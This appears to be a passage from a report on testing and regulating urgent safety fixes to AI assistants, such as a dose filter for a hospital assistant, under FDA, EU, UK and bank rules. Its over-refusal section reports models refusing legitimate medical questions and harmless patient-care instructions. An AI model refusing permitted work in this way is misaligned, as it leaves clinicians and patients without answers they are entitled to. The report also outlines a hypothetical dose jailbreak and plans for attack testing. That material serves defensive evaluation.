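An update can raise a model's average accuracy and still lose some answers that the old version got right. These losses are called negative flips. Sheng and Lu trace the idea to a 2021 study of image recognition by Yan and colleagues, which Xie and colleagues extended to language software the same year. In Sheng and Lu's experiments, updates that raised average accuracy by 4 to 20 points still lost correct answers. On one small programming test, the old models had solved 43 to 125 problems, and each update lost 10 to 17 of them.

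Sheng and Lu's models gave the same answer every time, but with most commercial models, some answers flip between right and wrong by chance. *Seeing vs. Counting* (2026) reports two identical runs of Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on the same 392 questions about diagrams. The model got 257 right the first time and 244 the second, with 28 answers changing from right to wrong and 15 from wrong to right. If a company had installed a patch between the two runs, its testers might have blamed the patch for all 28 new errors.

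In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) separated real changes from luck by asking three OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each of 900 questions 50 times per model, using otherwise identical requests. They counted a question as reliably better or worse only if the share of correct answers moved by at least 20 percentage points and the shift was too large to be chance. As a check, they shuffled the version labels 1,000 times, and they almost never found a change.

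| Update | Test | Change in average | Questions reliably better | Questions reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Graduate-level knowledge | +2.3 points | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Olympiad mathematics | +7.3 points | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Following instructions | +1.9 points | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Graduate-level knowledge | +1.4 points | 7.6% | 4.4% |
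| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Olympiad mathematics | −4.1 points | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Following instructions | −3.9 points | 6.7% | 13.3% |

A direct comparison of GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.6 Sol brought the total to nine comparisons. The average score rose in six of them, but in each of those six, performance got reliably worse on 4.4% to 8.3% of the questions.

A single run of each version would have been a poor way to find these losses. When Xu and Wu picked one run per version at random, 175 answers changed from right to wrong. Only 87 of those were reliable losses, and the comparison missed another 115. They also describe an earlier 2026 study by Cacioli, which asked small open models each question ten times. In that study, a single run missed 42% of the reliable changes and wrongly flagged 25% of the questions that had not changed.

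A model's score on one subject can fall while its overall score rises. GPT-5.5 did better than GPT-5.4 on the knowledge test as a whole but scored 3.2 points lower on the 57 medicine questions. GPT-5.6 Sol then scored 6.2 points higher than GPT-5.5 on those questions. Question sets this small give only weak evidence (GPT-5.5 gained 24 points on the six law questions), so a hospital needs a larger set about its own work.

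The measured size of a regression also depends on how testers grade. The 3.9-point fall in following instructions shrank to 0.04 points when the grading program allowed small differences in format. A person reading the answers might not have noticed anything wrong. But the dose filter holds any dose it can't parse, so the same kind of regression would send pharmacists many correct answers to check.

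Xu and Wu chose tests on which the models scored neither nearly perfectly nor very poorly, which probably raises the share of questions whose results changed. Like Sheng and Lu, they studied whole new models rather than narrow patches. For the dose assistant, the main risk of negative flips comes from the new fields the model has to fill in. Testers can run each question five times on each version, then run the questions whose results differ another 50 times. This takes far fewer runs than running every question 50 times, but it can miss smaller changes.

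Sheng and Lu also tried sending the 10% of requests most likely to go wrong back to the old model. This helps only if it fixes more answers than it makes worse, which it clearly did in one of the three examples they highlight. It would be especially unsuitable for a safety patch, because some of those requests would be attacks that still work on the old model.

### How many questions it takes to find wrongful refusals

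Suppose the old assistant wrongly refuses 2% of legitimate dose questions, and the company wants to know whether the fix has doubled this to 4%. For the dose filter, a "refusal" includes any answer that the filter holds for no good reason. If the company gives each version a different set of questions, the number it needs per version is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [0.02 · 0.98 + 0.04 · 0.96] / (0.04 − 0.02)² ≈ 1,140.

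The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the doubling (80% power). The terms in square brackets measure how much the two refusal rates vary by chance. Detecting a rise in the refusal rate from 2% to 10% takes about 135 questions per version, compared with about 3,800 for a rise from 2% to 3%.

Comparing both versions on the same questions can reduce these numbers, because it cancels out differences in how likely each question is to cause a refusal. Only the questions on which the versions disagree matter. If the fix only adds refusals, the company needs about 390 questions to detect the rise from 2% to 4%. If the fix newly refuses 2.5% of questions and newly answers 0.5%, it needs about 590. But if the old version's result on a question doesn't help predict the new version's, the company again needs about 1,140.

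Testers can measure a filter's effect by recording each answer before and after it passes through the filter. Both records come from the same run of the model, so any difference must come from the filter. Testers would have to check separately whether the new fields make the model itself refuse more often.

### What studies of over-refusal have found

Everyday questions rarely cause refusals, so testers need legitimate questions that look alarming. *OR-Bench* (2024), the first large test of over-refusal, collected 80,000 such prompts, including a set of 1,000 hard ones, and evaluated 32 models. For medicine, *CLINIC* (2025) suggests using frightening words in safe contexts. Its examples include killing bacteria, opioids in palliative care and the definition of a lethal dose of morphine.

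Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a filter it had deliberately set too wide. Soon afterwards, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) gave Fable 5 and three other models the same medical tests, reported in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*. Fable 5 refused 17.4% of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam and 20.0% of questions about research abstracts. Two earlier Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5 refused at most 0.4%. On a test that lists a patient's symptoms and asks for possible rare diseases, Fable 5 refused 1,115 of 1,122 cases.

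Fable 5 scored 79.7% on the licensing questions, below the older models' 94% to 96%. But it was right on 96.6% of the questions it answered. For 83.3% of the questions it missed, all three other models gave the correct answer. Testers who count refusals as wrong answers could easily mistake an overactive filter for a loss of medical knowledge.

Rewording the requests helped little. When the researchers removed the clinical role from the rare-disease prompt, Fable 5 still refused 90.7% of the cases it had refused before. The model also answered two cases of Marfan syndrome but refused a third from the same collection, so the diagnosis did not always predict the result. The researchers asked each question only once, so some refusals may have been due to chance.

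Okonkwo and colleagues could not determine the cause, but Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) suggests that the filter was the likely cause. Anthropic had launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked to avoid delaying its release by weeks or months. It then spent several weeks rewriting the filter's rules, consulting experts, retraining the filter and checking that it still caught harmful requests. In Anthropic's own tests, the new version blocked about 85% fewer biology requests. A company can likewise release an urgent patch that blocks too much and refine it later, but a hospital whose staff depend on the blocked answers may not be able to wait several weeks. Anthropic expected similar trouble with its filter for requests about AI development, and told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives as it responded to new threats.

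Refusal rates also depend heavily on the task. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) gave 72 models harmless instructions for a robot that looks after patients. The models refused 11.9% on average, but Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5%, although it had refused almost none of the exam questions in Okonkwo and colleagues' study. Models that refused more harmless instructions were no better at avoiding harmful ones. Testers therefore have to measure both over-refusal and resistance to attacks, because a good score on the second gives no information about the first.

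A low average refusal rate can hide refusals concentrated in one group. In *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), Claude Opus 5 refused 10 of 610 conversations about mental health, mostly questions about psychiatric drugs and requests from clinicians about patient care. Nurses who use a dose assistant ask these kinds of questions. Refusal rates can also vary by language. *HealMed* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-4o refused none of 400 medical questions in English but 2% in Zulu, so an English-only test would have missed the problem. GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% across all nine languages.

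All of these rates come from health questions, and they vary so much that a bank or agency can't use them. Each institution should write its own test questions. A legal aid office, for example, might include a tenant's question about what happens if they stop paying rent.

Testers should also record which model produced each answer, because they may otherwise grade the wrong system. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, several outside organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because Anthropic's system refused some of their prompts or sent them to a weaker model.

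### What fits into the time available

Computing time is rarely the main limit. Xu and Wu collected 135,000 answers in about two weeks while sending only 36 requests at a time. Writing good questions and judging the answers usually take longer than collecting them. A simple program can compare doses with the drug list, but a person has to judge the explanations and chart summaries.

A second AI model can do some of this grading, but having it grade more answers does not remove its errors. On three of four tests in *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), two AI graders with 30 questions gave more reliable scores than one grader could with any number of questions. On the fourth, one grader needed 153 questions to match them. *HealthBench-Psych* found that AI graders also differ in strictness, so the company should use the same graders for both versions and have a pharmacist check a sample of their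 marks.

The table below gives a possible plan for the dose assistant. The amount of human work is an estimate, and each longer test includes the shorter ones. Monitoring after release should focus on the unknowns in the last column.

| Time | Attack and variants | Intended use | Legitimate requests | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 300 runs of the original attack and 50 variants | 200 common questions, five runs on each version | 135 alarming but legitimate questions on both versions, enough to notice a jump in refusals from 2% to 10% | Whether the original attack still works less than 1% of the time; most new kinds of attack; whether refusals have doubled |
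| 2 days | 3,000 runs of the original attack; 300 new variants, including other languages, long records and planted instructions; a day of attempts by people who know the fix | 50 more runs of every question whose results differed; a pharmacist reads a sample of explanations | 600 questions on both versions, usually enough to notice a rise from 2% to 4% | Refusals concentrated in one patient group or language; faults with rare drug combinations; what a persistent attacker could find |
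| 2 weeks | Outside testers attack the fix, the company repairs it, and they attack again | The whole suite, 50 runs on each version; nurses use the assistant in simulated shifts | 600 questions for each important patient group and language | Attacks that nobody has thought of; very rare failures; how staff habits change over months; later changes by the model provider |

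## Getting an urgent fix through medical device rules

The software company now has a dose filter and some evidence that it works. If the assistant is a medical device, the company must also find out whether a regulator has to approve the filter before release, and whether it must report the filter afterwards. Some fixes must be reported but don't need approval, and a company that confuses the two requirements may delay a fix it could have released that evening.

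### Whether the assistant is a device at all

Under US law, software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. In section 520(o) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, Congress excluded software functions that handle administrative work, many patient records and some advice to health professionals. Functions that give advice are excluded only if professionals can review the reasons for the advice themselves, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

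A tool like Heidi, whose maker intends it only for writing clinical notes, often falls outside the US definition of a medical device. A jailbreak that makes it offer diagnoses does not change what its maker intends. FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) warns that "a non-device function could be hacked to perform a device function" and harm patients, but the warning is for companies whose products also include or connect to a device.

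The dose assistant could fall on either side. If it displays the drug-list entry, the patient's weight and the arithmetic beside each dose, the company can argue that nurses can check the advice themselves. That argument is much weaker if the assistant gives only a number and nurses prepare the drug from it.

Utah could relax its own rules for Doctronic's prescription system, but no state can change the federal definition of a medical device, so a state pilot doesn't settle whether a system counts as one.

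The maker of an excluded tool can release a fix as soon as its own change control and its customers allow. But suppose the dose assistant is a device that FDA cleared two years ago.

### When FDA has to agree first

Most moderate-risk devices reach the US market through a 510(k), a submission showing that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The highest-risk devices need premarket approval (PMA), which requires the maker to show directly that the device is safe and effective. A later change to a 510(k) device needs a new 510(k) if it "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device" or greatly alters the intended use. The threshold is lower for PMA devices because, with some exceptions, FDA requires a supplement to the approval for any change that affects safety or effectiveness.

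Routine security patches typically need no advance review. FDA counts a patch as routine if it only strengthens security or fixes flaws whose risk to patients is already acceptably low. In one of its examples, a wrong database setting in a laboratory analyser lets an intruder read patient information but not alter it. The maker tells customers the correct setting and keeps a record. A patch is not routine if the flaw has a reasonable probability of causing serious harm or death. A patch for the dose jailbreak is therefore not routine, at least on wards where nurses act directly on what the screen shows.

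Whether a non-routine patch needs a new 510(k) depends on what the patch changes as well as on how dangerous the flaw was. In its 2017 guidance on software changes, FDA lets a maker simply document a change that only strengthens security or only returns the device to the specification FDA cleared. A new 510(k) is likely to be needed if the change adds a safeguard against a situation that could cause significant harm, or could significantly affect clinical performance.

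The dose filter could fit either description. If the cleared specification already required a pharmacist to confirm any dose above the listed maximum before a nurse saw it, the filter makes the assistant do what FDA cleared it to do, and a record may be enough. If the specification contained no such requirement, the filter is a new safeguard against a possibly fatal error. The company can't easily call it a pure security change either, because the filter also holds some legitimate doses.

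FDA aims to decide an ordinary 510(k) within 90 days of its own review time. For a special 510(k), a shorter route for some changes to a maker's own device, the target is 30 days. Either is far too long to leave the jailbreak uncontained. The hospital can require pharmacists to confirm each dose without waiting for FDA, because that changes how staff use the device, not the device itself.

For PMA devices, federal rules (21 CFR 814.39(d)) let a maker put certain safety changes into effect before FDA approves them. The maker sends a supplement marked "Special PMA Supplement—Changes Being Effected", explains the reasons and waits only for FDA to acknowledge receipt. The listed changes are mostly to labelling, such as a stronger warning or clearer instructions, and the rest are extra quality controls or tests in manufacturing. A company could use this route to warn nurses about the jailbreak,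 but probably not to add a filter, because that changes the product's design. For the filter, the company could ask FDA for a real-time supplement, in which it and FDA review a minor change together in a meeting or similar forum.

| Fix | If the assistant has a 510(k) | If it has a PMA | What FDA has not settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a sentence to the system prompt | A record, if the sentence only restores cleared behaviour; otherwise perhaps a new 510(k) | Probably a supplement, since the sentence is there to make doses safer | How much testing shows that a new prompt has left other tasks alone |
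| Add a filter that holds unsafe doses | Probably a new 510(k), unless the cleared specification already required the limit | A supplement, possibly a real-time one | Whether a filter can count as a security change if it also holds legitimate answers |
| Replace the model | Almost certainly a new 510(k), unless an authorised change plan covers it | A supplement, with the same exception | What the company must do when the AI developer changes the model without telling it |

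The entries on prompts and filters are inferences from rules that FDA wrote for conventional software. A company in doubt should call its FDA reviewers on the day it confirms the flaw. If it releases a significant change without the required clearance, the device is no longer legally on the market.

### Reporting the fix within 30 and 60 days

Another federal rule, 21 CFR part 806, covers corrections, meaning repairs, modifications or relabelling of devices already in use. A company that makes a correction to reduce a risk to health must report it to FDA within ten working days of starting, so the report doesn't delay the fix. Companies may still want to avoid reporting, since FDA can classify the correction as a recall and publish it.

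In its 2016 guidance, FDA says it does not intend to enforce this duty for a security flaw with uncontrolled risk if the company meets four conditions:

1. Nobody knows of a death or serious adverse event linked to the flaw.
2. Within 30 days of learning of the flaw, the company tells customers and users about it, identifies interim controls and develops a plan to bring the risk down to an acceptable level. It also records why it chose that timetable.
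3. Within 60 days of learning of the flaw, the company fixes it, validates the change and distributes the fix. Afterwards it follows up with users as needed.
4. The company takes an active part in an information sharing and analysis organisation (ISAO), a group whose members exchange warnings about security threats, and gives the group its customer notices.

If the pharmacist's report reaches the company on 1 March, the deadlines are 31 March and 30 April. Both periods start when the company learns of the flaw, so a slow investigation leaves less time for the fix.

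The first condition is the easiest to fail. If the company searches its past conversations and finds a patient who needed emergency treatment after an overdose, it must report the correction. It must usually also report the injury within 30 days under a separate rule, 21 CFR part 803. Because the condition refers to *known* harm, a company has a reason not to search very hard, so hospitals should ask for the search results in writing.

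A young software company may well fail the fourth condition, which is membership of an ISAO. In one of FDA's examples, a maker learns that a password built into the software of its implanted heart device could let an unauthorised person reprogram it. The maker distributes a validated patch within 60 days but still has to report because it doesn't belong to an ISAO. In another example, a maker that doesn't yet have a patch controls the risk by telling hospitals within 30 days to disconnect the device from their networks, then sends out a patch before day 60.

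The two limits only determine which companies are excused from reporting. They don't permit a company to delay a fix. If the dose filter is ready on day 4, a company that holds it until day 59 meets the limit but leaves nurses exposed for eight weeks. If a company doesn't remedy an uncontrolled risk, the device may violate the law regardless of what the company has reported.

### A fix that does more harm than the flaw

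FDA says interim controls should not add more risk than the flaw, and the same test applies to the final fix. Companies must also validate that a fix works "without unintentionally creating exposure to other risks". A fix that makes a language model refuse requests it should answer is therefore a regulatory problem as well as a nuisance.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the jailbreak would cause one life-threatening overdose every two months across all the hospitals. A filter that refuses every opioid dose above the listed maximum would prevent these overdoses, but each month 30 palliative-care patients would wait hours for pain relief while a nurse looked for a doctor. FDA gives no formula for weighing a rare, life-threatening overdose against many hours of pain. The company's actual filter avoids most of this tradeoff, provided that pharmacists check held doses within minutes. The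 record of the decision should estimate both the overdoses prevented and the delays in pain relief, because the first estimate alone does not show that the fix passes the test.

Comparing the fix only with the original flaw can also be too lenient. Once the hospital has blocked all dose questions, very little of the original risk remains. A filter that allows dose questions again might let through one unsafe dose a year, which is much safer than leaving the jailbreak unblocked but more dangerous than keeping the block. The company should compare the filter with both, and account for the work and delay the block causes.

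### What newer cybersecurity law adds

The 2016 guidance is advice, but Congress has since made some patching compulsory. Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act applies to any "cyber device", meaning one that includes software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to cyber threats. An assistant that sends questions to a hosted model will normally meet this definition. The maker of a cyber device must release patches for known unacceptable flaws on a regular cycle that it can justify. It must patch critical flaws that could cause uncontrolled risks "as soon as possible out of cycle", but the section sets no fixed number of days.

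FDA explained these duties in guidance that it reissued on 3 February 2026. *FDA replaces cybersecurity guidance for medical devices, again*, published by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, covers the previous version from June 2025, which already had a separate chapter on cyber devices. The February version adds references to new FDA quality rules, which took effect a day earlier and adopt the international standard ISO 13485, but it did not introduce the duty to patch.

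FDA expects a cyber device's maker to submit a plan that identifies the people responsible, the timeline for developing patches and the rate at which updates can reach devices. The maker should also assess a flaw separately for each version still in use. FDA also recommends a document describing how an attack could harm many patients at once. The dose assistant's maker would need to take this document seriously, because every hospital it supplies may depend on the same hosted model.

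These duties arise when a company submits an application, including a new 510(k) for a change. A company with an older device may therefore have to prepare its first patching plan and list of software components while trying to get an urgent fix cleared. FDA accepts less paperwork for changes unlikely to affect cybersecurity, such as a new algorithm that does not change the software's structure or connections.

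That example suits conventional software better than language models. Retraining can make a model easier to jailbreak even when its structure doesn't change, as Lowet and Kurzeja found with their adapters. A company that retrains its model should rerun its attack tests even if it qualifies for the shorter paperwork.

### Agreeing a change with FDA in advance

A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) lets a company make a significant change without a new submission, because FDA has already reviewed the change and the method for testing it. FDA issued the current guidance on these plans for AI devices in August 2025. It keeps the three parts of the December 2024 version:

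- The **description of modifications** lists each planned change, including how often the company expects to make it and whether all sites will get the same version.
- The **modification protocol** sets out how the company will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release it.
- The **impact assessment** weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and combined with the others.

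FDA wants only a limited number of specific changes that a company can verify and validate. Suitable changes include retraining to improve measured performance, accepting new sources of the same kind of data, and improving results for a particular group of patients. The device must keep its intended use. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) reports that the August version of the guidance also covers when a change still needs a new submission.

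FDA illustrates the limits with invented devices. In one example, software monitors intensive-care patients for signs of instability, and its plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms without losing too much sensitivity. The maker can release a retrained version without a new submission if it passes the planned tests. If a retrained version can also predict instability before it begins, the maker needs a new submission to advertise this ability, because the plan doesn't cover it.

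In another example, the maker of software that recommends ventilator settings wanted to make a change that was included in its plan. But the maker had to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in the protocol, and that alone required a new submission.

A company can therefore use a PCCP to fix an unforeseen jailbreak only if the plan already described that type of change and the tests it must pass. The company need not have predicted the exact words of the attack. But it can't add a new type of change to the plan on the day it discovers the jailbreak, because FDA generally has to review changes to the plan too. A significant change that departs from an authorised plan generally makes the device illegal to sell.

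A plan may also be unable to cover safety fixes. In a draft for all types of device, FDA (2024) quotes the legal condition for clearing a plan, that the device "remains safe and effective without any such change". FDA also treats changes that could introduce new risks as generally unsuitable for a plan. The FDA Group's *Guidance Breakdown* (2024), a consultancy's summary of the draft, lists changes to address safety issues or recalls among those that generally don't belong in a plan.

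The obstacle may be smaller than it seems, because the guidance for AI devices accepts changes intended to "maintain or improve" safety, and a device can be safe when FDA clears it even if someone later invents a new attack. A plan to keep an existing filter up to date seems defensible, but not a plan to repair whatever turns out to be dangerous. The company should ideally include a filter in the product from the start, so that a later update adjusts a known risk instead of introducing a new one. It should also ask FDA early whether the plan can be used for urgent updates.

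### A draft entry for a filter update

Suppose the assistant went on sale with a small trained model, the dose detector, that finds doses in free text, and the ordinary code that compares doses with the drug list. A new jailbreak makes the assistant write "give two of the blue tablets", which the detector doesn't recognise as a dose. The entry below would let the company retrain the detector. Its numbers are illustrative.

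| Part of the plan | Draft entry |
|---|---|
| Planned change | Retrain the detector to recognise forms of dose that it has missed. Expect four updates a year, plus one whenever staff confirm a dangerous miss. Staff release each update by hand, and every hospital gets the same version. The language model, the drug limits and the intended use stay the same. |
| Data | Test on 300 new unsafe answers and 600 legitimate ones that the engineers have not seen, including answers about children and palliative care. Two pharmacists label each answer separately, and a third settles disagreements. |
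| Retraining | Change the detector's weights but not its design. |
| Tests to pass | The filter holds all 300 new unsafe answers. It holds every unsafe answer in the permanent test set that the original or latest version held. Compared with the original version, the rise in wrongly held answers is below 2 percentage points, at the upper end of its 95% confidence range. |
| If a test fails | Record the failure and do not release the update. |
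| Release | Tell every hospital what has changed, update the labelling and version number, and keep the previous detector ready. Restore it if pharmacists cannot check held doses within 15 minutes. |
| Impact | Fewer unsafe doses reach nurses, but some patients may wait longer for a legitimate one. Pharmacists' checks limit the wait. |

The company tests each update for wrongly held answers against the original version. If it compared each update only with the previous one, a series of updates could all pass and still add up to a large increase. FDA asks for tests against both the original and the latest version.

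With this entry, the company could fix the blue-tablet attack without a new submission. It couldn't use the entry for a jailbreak that makes the assistant use the wrong body weight, because the resulting dose might be under the listed maximum and the detector can't identify such a dose as unsafe.

The company must also be able to carry out the protocol in an emergency. If it can find only 80 new unsafe answers in two days, it can't release the update under the plan, just as the ventilator company couldn't use a different standard. It could avoid this by stating in the original protocol that a language model may write some of the test answers and that pharmacists will check them. The company may still have to report the update as a correction under part 806, because a PCCP replaces only the new submission.

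### EU rules

How the EU's Medical Device Regulation (Regulation 2017/745) treats software also depends on what the maker intends it to do. Software that gives information for treatment decisions is in class IIa or higher. If those decisions could cause death or irreversible harm, it is in class III, the highest class. A dose assistant could well be in class III.

Notified bodies, which are independent organisations designated by national authorities, certify such devices. A notified body must approve any change that could affect the safety and performance of a class III device. For lower classes that need certification, the maker must tell the notified body about planned substantial changes to its quality system or range of devices.

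EU law also uses the term "significant change" in a separate rule on whether a device certified under the older directives may stay on sale during the move to the new regulation. EU guidance on that rule generally treats bug fixes and security updates as not significant, but a company can't assume that a notified body will treat them the same way for a device certified under the new regulation.

A change that reduces the risk of a serious incident is a field safety corrective action. The maker normally reports it to the national authority before carrying it out, but in an emergency the maker can act first. The maker also sends users a field safety notice explaining the danger and what to do. If a serious incident has already happened, the maker must report it within 15 days, or within 10 days for a death or an unexpected serious decline in health, and within two days for a serious threat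 to public health.

The emergency exception applies to the report to the authority but not to the notified body's approval. A company with a class III assistant could therefore switch off dosing and warn hospitals at once, but it would still need approval for the filter. A national authority can allow an unapproved device in the interest of patient safety, but the company has to submit a justified request.

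The EU's AI Act will add duties for AI devices that a notified body must assess. A device will need a new assessment after a substantial modification, which is a change that the maker did not plan in the original assessment and that affects compliance with the Act or alters the intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn, changes that the maker specified in advance and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications. This exemption resembles a PCCP. If a maker has reason to think its system breaks the Act's requirements, the maker must immediately correct, disable, withdraw or recall the system, as appropriate, and inform the organisations that use it.

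As adopted in 2024, the Act applies these duties to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying that date to as late as 2 August 2028. Under either timeline, a company fixing a dose assistant in December 2026 does not yet have to follow them, but a company designing a new assistant should document its planned filter updates now.

### UK rules

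Great Britain still uses the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which grew out of older EU law, while Northern Ireland follows the EU's current regulation. Under the 2002 rules, much stand-alone software falls into class I, for which the maker declares compliance itself. A new filter for a dose assistant might therefore need no outside approval in Great Britain, though it might need a notified body's approval in the EU. But if the company relies on its EU certificate to sell the assistant in Great Britain, it has to keep that certificate valid.

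Stronger monitoring rules took effect in Britain in June 2025. Makers must report serious incidents and field safety corrective actions to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). The time limits for reporting incidents are close to the EU's.

A note-taking tool may be more likely to count as a device in England than in the US. NHS England said in its 2025 guidance that note-taking tools using generative AI to summarise consultations would probably qualify as medical devices. Health software in England must also meet clinical safety standards, whether or not it is a device. These standards require both the maker and the hospital to keep a record of hazards and review it when the software changes. A maker that avoids device rules therefore still has to explain why its urgent fix is safe.

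In 2023 the MHRA, FDA and Health Canada jointly published principles for predetermined change control plans (PCCPs). The principles are advisory, and British law does not yet offer a general equivalent of the US plan.

### One dose filter in three places

Suppose hospitals in Boston, Lyon and Leeds use the same assistant, and the company wants to add the same dose filter to each.

| Question | Boston | Lyon | Leeds |
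|---|---|---|---|
| Who may have to approve the filter first? | FDA, unless the filter only restores cleared behaviour or an authorised PCCP covers it | A notified body, if the assistant is in class III | Possibly nobody outside the company, if the assistant is in class I |
| When does the regulator hear about it? | Within 10 working days of the start of the correction, unless the company meets the four conditions | Beforehand, or afterwards in an emergency | Under duties close to the EU's |
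| When do users hear about it? | As soon as possible, and within 30 days if the company wants to be excused from the report | Without delay, in a field safety notice | Without delay, in a field safety notice |
| Can the company agree the change in advance? | Yes, in a PCCP | Not yet under the AI Act, though the notified body may discuss planned changes | Not through a general legal route |

The company might be able to release the filter in Leeds days or months before Boston or Lyon. It should do so if the tests support it, because making patients in Leeds wait would not protect anyone elsewhere. But it will then have to support two versions of the assistant and keep separate evidence for each. Pharmacists in Boston and Lyon would have to keep confirming every dose until the approvals arrive, so the company should send its submissions the same day and tell those hospitals how long the extra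 work may last.

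## Getting an urgent fix through bank model rules

A US bank does not normally need a regulator's permission to add a filter to its own AI assistant. The bank's staff decide whether the change is safe, and government examiners may review that decision months later. An urgent fix can therefore go live sooner in a bank than in a medical device, but the bank knows less than a device maker about what its regulator will accept.

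Banks make such decisions through model risk management, which developed around statistical models. A typical model uses an applicant's income and debts to estimate how likely they are to repay a loan. If the estimate is wrong, or staff use the model for a purpose its developers didn't intend, the bank may lend to people who can't repay. To limit this risk, banks keep a list of their models, validate them, monitor how they perform and have someone look for faults in them.

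US regulators call this fault-finding "effective challenge". The challenger needs enough expertise to criticise the model, enough independence to stay objective and enough standing in the bank to get the model changed. All three are hard to find quickly. An engineer who wrote the fix isn't independent of it, and a junior reviewer brought in at short notice may not have the standing to stop the release.

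### From SR 11-7 to SR 26-2

For fifteen years, the main US guidance on bank models was SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the supervisor of national banks, issued in 2011. On 17 April 2026, these two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

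The new guidance is much less specific. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two texts, notes that SR 11-7 called for banks to review each model at least once a year. SR 11-7 also suggested ways to keep validators independent, such as tying their pay to the quality of their reviews, and called for contingency plans in case a supplier's model became unavailable. SR 26-2 sets no review interval, covers independence only briefly and does not explicitly call for contingency plans.

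SR 26-2 is also unenforceable. The agencies wrote that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism", but in a footnote they kept the right to act against violations of law and "unsafe or unsound practices" caused by poor management of model risk. Examiners can't criticise a bank merely for skipping a step in the guidance, but they may be able to if skipping it put the bank in danger.

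It is uncertain how often they will do so. In August 2026 the OCC (2026) announced a final rule, issued jointly with the FDIC, on unsafe or unsound practices and on the formal notices regulators use to tell a bank to correct a problem. In October the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee urged regulators to scrap recent policies that raise the threshold for criticising banks, out of concern that they could obstruct oversight of growing AI risks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

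### Using a model before its validation is complete

Validation generally comes before a model's first use, but SR 26-2 says "an urgent business need" may require a bank to use a model sooner. The bank should then look harder at the model's limitations when deciding whether to use it, explain those limitations to the people concerned, and choose suitable controls, such as limits on use and closer monitoring.

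This passage is about using a model and does not mention changing one. A bank with an urgent fix can argue that the patched version is in effect a new model on its first day of use. That argument has some support, because the agencies list the "frequency and scope of model changes" among the factors that affect when validation takes place. SR 11-7 was clearer about changes, since it asked banks to validate material ones, but its allowance for early use was for cases where a bank lacked data, not time.

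The argument for extending the passage to safety patches seems sound, because delaying a patch leaves a known flaw in use, while a bank that delays a new model can carry on as before. The argument is weaker if the bank can easily switch the model off. For example, if staff could answer every complaint by phone for a week, the bank would have less urgent need to release a half-tested fix.

The passage allows a bank to release a fix before its validation is complete. The validation is still expected, but the passage sets no deadline for it. The bank should set one before the release, because once a fix seems to work, the people who would finish the validation usually have other things to do.

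### Generative AI is outside the guidance

A bank that patches a language model can apply SR 26-2 only by analogy. The agencies excluded generative AI and agentic AI (systems that plan and carry out tasks) because these technologies are "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks should use their general risk management to determine the right controls. Sullivan & Cromwell conclude that the expectations for everything else a bank does still apply to these systems.

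SR 26-2 also excludes simple arithmetic and rule-based software that has no statistical or economic theory behind it. Suppose a bank adds two filters to an assistant that runs on a language model. One is ordinary code that checks a sum of money against the bank's records. The other is a small trained classifier that estimates the probability that a reply promises money. The language model and the code are both outside SR 26-2, but the classifier may well be inside it, because it uses statistics to produce a number and doesn't generate text. The guidance could then cover a safety patch but not the system it protects. It makes more sense to validate the assistant as a whole, since customers see only the combined result.

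The agencies know about the gap. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), its April bulletin on the new guidance, announced that they would issue a request for information "in the near future". It would cover model risk management in general and banks' use of AI in particular, including generative and agentic AI. By early December 2026 the request did not appear to have come out, so nobody outside the agencies knows its exact questions. (In November the agencies extended the comment period for a different proposal, on managing the risks of outside suppliers.)

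In the meantime, the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners dated 4 November, partly fills the gap. "Super intelligence" is the US government's current term for AI. The framework applies mainly to generative and agentic systems. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), it creates no new expectations for banks, but it shows what examiners may ask about. Several of its suggestions bear on an urgent fix:

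- A bank may reassess an AI system after a material change, looking at how serious and how reversible a mistake would be.
- It may write down in advance when staff should suspend the system or review its output.
- It may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of its checks to how fast the system changes, how much its answers vary and whether a supplier keeps updating the model.
- For systems that act with more autonomy or greater consequences, it may rehearse containment, suspension and recovery.

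The OCC (2026) would have banks judge risk by consequences rather than by how advanced the technology is. In its example, a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafts. By the same reasoning, an assistant that can pay refunds needs tighter change control than one that can only provide information about them.

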